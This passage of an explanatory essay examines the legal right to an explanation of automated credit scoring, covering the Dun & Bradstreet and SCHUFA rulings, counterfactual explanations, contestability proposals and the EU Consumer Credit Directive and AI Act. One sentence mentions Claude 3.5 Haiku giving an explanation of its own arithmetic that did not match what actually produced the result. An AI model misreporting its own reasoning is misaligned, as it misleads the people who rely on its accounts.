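Another Austrian case settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what Dun & Bradstreet had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

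The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. This requires much more than general information about a system. The word "actually" should also rule out a plausible reason that played no part in the result.

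Sending the applicant the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Few people could learn anything from a file of 500 decision trees like Rotterdam's. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the applicant to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. The judges in Eric Loomis's case, by contrast, ruled on his COMPAS scores without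 learning how the program weighed his answers.

### Germany's four SCHUFA judgments

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to four people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that SCHUFA won all four appeals and that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But the court's written reasons include much that SCHUFA had resisted.

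SCHUFA had sent each claimant a table of the scores it had given companies over the previous 12 months, showing the probability that the person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's letter, in which the probabilities SCHUFA had given a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent. SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants wanted to understand the method behind the tables and recover their legal costs from before the lawsuits. A regional court in Chemnitz rejected the man's request for an explanation. The Dresden court then ordered SCHUFA to provide part of it, including the weights.

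The Federal Court set that order aside because the right to an explanation exists only if a particular score was decisive for a particular contract. The Dresden court must now check this for each score. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the claimants must also rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges doubted that the right covers the "base score", since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves.

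But if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. In 2014, under an earlier data protection law, the same court had let SCHUFA keep its weights secret.

The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the person down soon afterwards, a court may presume that the score was the reason. The applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records to prove it. The judges named six higher regional courts that had asked consumers for too much proof. The presumption would not have helped in the Austrian case, because the lower court had not established that there was a refusal to explain.

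It is less clear how detailed SCHUFA's explanation must be. Rijo lists the types of data SCHUFA uses, including "general data", which combines date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used in business dealings. Someone who learned only how much general data counted would not know whether their age or their addresses had lowered the score. The Court of Justice requires that people can understand which of their data a company used and how, so the Dresden court may have to ask for more detail. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, had already held that a bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight.

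Hubrig mainly objects that people can see how scoring works only after it has harmed them. Someone who suspects an error must wait until a bank or landlord refuses them. The wording of Article 15 supports the German and Austrian judges, because it ties the right to this information to automated decisions under Article 22. Checking scoring before it harms anyone therefore falls mainly to data protection authorities, and the one in Hesse had been satisfied with SCHUFA's answers in the earlier case.

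Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed scores with one that uses 12 criteria. The old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and over 100 of those criteria were "partly hard to explain", according to slides by Blasek (2025). The Federal Court's reasoning also applies to the new score, because the court interpreted the GDPR rather than SCHUFA's old formula.

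### A score with two inputs

Suppose a bureau uses this invented formula, with income in thousands of euros a year and a pass mark of 50:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 6 × recent moves

An applicant earns €36,000 and has moved home twice recently.

| Version of the applicant | Income | Moves | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 36 | 2 | 46 | Refused |
| €8,000 more income | 44 | 2 | 50 | Passed |
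| One move fewer | 36 | 1 | 52 | Passed |

The bureau could truthfully put either change in its refusal letter. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for such explanations, called counterfactuals, in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual is short, and an applicant can follow it without knowing statistics. The company can find one by running the model on altered data, even if nobody can read the model, and disclosing it reveals little about the formula. It can help applicants understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, or see what to change before they apply again.

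Their method looks for the smallest change that would alter the result. To compare euros with moves, it divides each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

distance = change in income / typical variation in income + change in moves / typical variation in moves

If income typically varies by €10,000 and the number of moves by 1, the extra €8,000 is a distance of 0.8 and one fewer move is a distance of 1, so the letter would mention income. If income typically varies by only €6,000, the extra €8,000 is a distance of 1.33, and the letter would mention the move. As with Shapley attribution, the main reason can depend on whom the bureau uses for comparison. Wachter and her co-authors recognised that a person may need several counterfactuals, and sending both here would avoid the problem.

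Neither letter shows whether it is right to count moves. People who move often may default more. The moves could also be a proxy for renting, being young or having recently arrived in the country, or the six-point penalty could be an accident of the training data. The formula and both letters would be the same in every case. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to compare the repayment records of people with the same income who have moved different numbers of times, and check which groups the penalty affects most.

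Even a clear statistical link to default might not be enough to justify using a piece of data. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, argues that excluding statistically relevant data can make scores worse, and that banning whole categories of data does not necessarily protect consumers. Bitkom is right that a less accurate score can also harm people, since lenders would refuse some who would have paid. But if recent immigrants move twice as often as other people and default no more often, a penalty for frequent moves could improve the score's overall accuracy and still lead lenders to refuse many reliable immigrants.

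### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

A counterfactual can tell applicants how to get a different decision next time, but many want to show that the decision they received was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls the first aim recourse and the second contestability. Wachter and her co-authors had hoped counterfactuals would serve both, but the paper argues that they are poor evidence for contesting a decision.

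They judge a decision by the lender's own standards. A refusal is "normatively" wrong if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically" wrong if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, was above the lender's threshold:

accept if P(repays | applicant's true data) > threshold

Suppose a lender requires at least a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have an 80 per cent chance. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct because each falls below the threshold. About 80 of the refusals are still normatively wrong because those applicants would have repaid, but nobody can know in advance which ones.

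A counterfactual describes a nearly identical person who would have passed. If two people this similar should get the same result, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be accepting the applicant with €44,000. Sometimes both decisions are right, as when a lender refuses someone aged 17 and accepts someone aged 18. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant, and Anchors finds conditions that almost always lead to the same decision. When their output contradicts common sense, the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case, but most models make mistakes somewhere.

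Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving applicants other evidence, starting with how often equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a lender trains 200 models on the same data, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other. All 200 predict about equally well, but 130 refuse the applicant and 70 accept. Whichever answer is correct, at least 70 of the models are wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it used, then

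chance that the decision is wrong ≥ smaller of 70/200 and 130/200 = 35 per cent

This is a good reason to have a person look at the case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically, because the lender can point out that most of its models agree with the refusal.

Mistakes in the data are stronger evidence. If one of the two moves belonged to someone else with the same name, the applicant's correct score is 52, and a lender that trusts its formula has to accept that result. Of the two counterfactuals, only the one about moves would have alerted this applicant to the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see all the data held about them and to be able to try a limited number of changes in the model. Even three queries can reveal the whole formula for the two-input score: no income and no moves gives 40, an income of 10 with no moves gives 45,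 and one move with no income gives 34.

Applicants should also be able to submit facts the model did not use. The applicant might show that both moves were for promotions with the same employer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using such extra facts cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the lender makes the best possible predictions from them. A real lender has no model for a letter about promotions, so the applicant would have to persuade an employee that the moves are not a sign of risk.

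Freiesleben and colleagues believe the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, through the right to an explanation and the right to express their view. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, however, the Court suggested only counterfactuals. The proposals would also cost money, since a lender would have to train and check many models and answer applicants' letters. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender cannot support people who contest its decisions, it may be wrong to automate those decisions at all.

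Their proposals do less for someone who objects to the rule itself. They hold lenders to the lenders' own standards and deliberately leave aside the objection that an accurate prediction can still be unfair. An applicant whose data is correct, who is refused by all 200 models and who has no further facts to offer could still reasonably object to losing points for moving home. A counterfactual can sometimes help with this kind of objection. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant learns that they would have been approved at 50 or younger. They can't act on that, but it could support a complaint of age discrimination.

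### Reasons instead of technical explanations

Górski instead complains that technical explanations address developers' questions. Weights and charts help a developer find errors, but studies have found that people without technical training, including lawyers, do not know what to do with them. A company that sends them to consumers may meet its formal duty without helping anyone, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

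Górski proposes that companies justify their decisions much as courts do. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but is not expected to report the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness also cannot merely write that the expert decided the matter. On this view, a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score should have to do more than cite the score.

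European data protection authorities have endorsed guidelines that ask for something similar. A company should say which categories of data it uses, how it builds a person's profile, why the data and the profile are relevant, and how it uses the profile in the decision. For the invented score, the company would explain why moves help predict repayment, which neither counterfactual does, and the applicant could dispute that explanation.

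A justification may not match the real cause of a decision, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications for credit decisions, but he acknowledges that they can invent facts, and he would add a layer of logical rules to support them. The Court's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" is a better safeguard, because the company must then start from what its model did. The bureau therefore needs both Górski's reasons and the technical explanation, since it must establish that the moves lowered the applicant's score by 12 points before it can usefully defend the penalty.

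### Three European laws

Since November 20, 2026, people refused credit have also been able to rely on national laws that implement the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a third right to an explanation.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions made solely by automated means, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
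| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be the credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved, its significance and the likely consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | May 25, 2018 | November 20, 2026 | Originally August 2, 2026, but duties for these high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 |

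The Directive is the most useful of the three for someone refused a loan. Its duty applies whenever automated processing is "involved", so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision, without first proving that a bureau's score was decisive. But a lender that buys its scores may not know how the bureau calculated them, and will need the bureau's help to explain them.

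The Directive also limits what lenders may consider. They must use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender might have to defend considering how often an applicant has moved home, even if this predicts default, because it is debatable whether moving is an economic circumstance.

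EU countries had until November 20, 2025 to write the Directive into national law, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German bill. The committee published the report in April 2026, so Germany missed the deadline. A new German rule on scoring took effect on the same day as the Directive's duties. Blasek describes an earlier draft that would have made bureaus disclose, in plain language, the data they used and the weights of the criteria that most affected a score.

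The Directive would probably not help CK, because it generally does not cover contracts for a continuing service, such as a phone line, that the customer pays for in instalments while using it. People refused a phone contract or a flat because of a score still depend mainly on the GDPR.

Article 86 could help some refused applicants when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An applicant cannot safely rely on Article 86 before then. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it will not apply to credit scoring, because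 the Directive already provides that right.

### What a company can say about a model it has never examined

Suppose the bureau bought its two-input score as part of a software package and has never examined how it works. In CK's case, the Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet should at least have given sufficient reasons for being unable to provide the information. A company may therefore be able to say that it cannot explain a score, but it has to say why. Never having examined the model is a poor reason here, because the bureau runs it every day and can re-enter the applicant's data with one move instead of two to see whether the score changes.

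Each statement it might make to the applicant requires a different amount of work.

| Statement | What the bureau must have done |
|---|---|
| "We used your income and your recent moves." | Kept a record of the inputs |
| "With one move fewer you would have passed." | Run the same version of the model on changed data |
| "Each move costs six points." | Read the formula, or tested enough cases to work it out |
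| "People who move often are more likely to default." | Compared moves with repayment in past records |
| "The penalty does not unfairly affect immigrants." | Compared scores and repayment between groups, and judged whether any difference was justified |

A bureau that has done no analysis can honestly make only the first statement, provided it kept the record. It can produce the second in a few seconds if it still has the same version of the model. For the fourth and fifth, it needs repayment histories and perhaps information about applicants' origins that it does not hold. If it guesses that people who move often default more and says so in a letter, it has not described the principles actually applied, even if the guess turns out to be right.

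If the bureau used a large neural network, it might be unable to make the third statement even after a serious effort, because a move might have no fixed weight, like the inputs to Rotterdam's model. The bureau could still explain what it had tried and provide counterfactuals. It would be in a much better position than if it had never looked, although an applicant who wants to contest the decision may be no better off.

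The bureau also has to justify using the data. Bitkom accepts that a company has no legal basis for processing data that have no statistical relevance to a score. If so, a bureau that has never tested whether moves predict default cannot show that it may use them, whatever it tells the applicant. The guidelines Górski cites lead to the same problem, because a company cannot explain why its data are relevant if it does not know whether they are.

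Still, the bureau could send a letter saying that one fewer move would have changed the result without having tested the penalty for moving. The letter would be accurate, and it is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. The applicant would not learn from it that the penalty was untested, and the right to an explanation probably does not cover the bureau's test results. A data protection authority can order the bureau to produce those results or admit that it has none.
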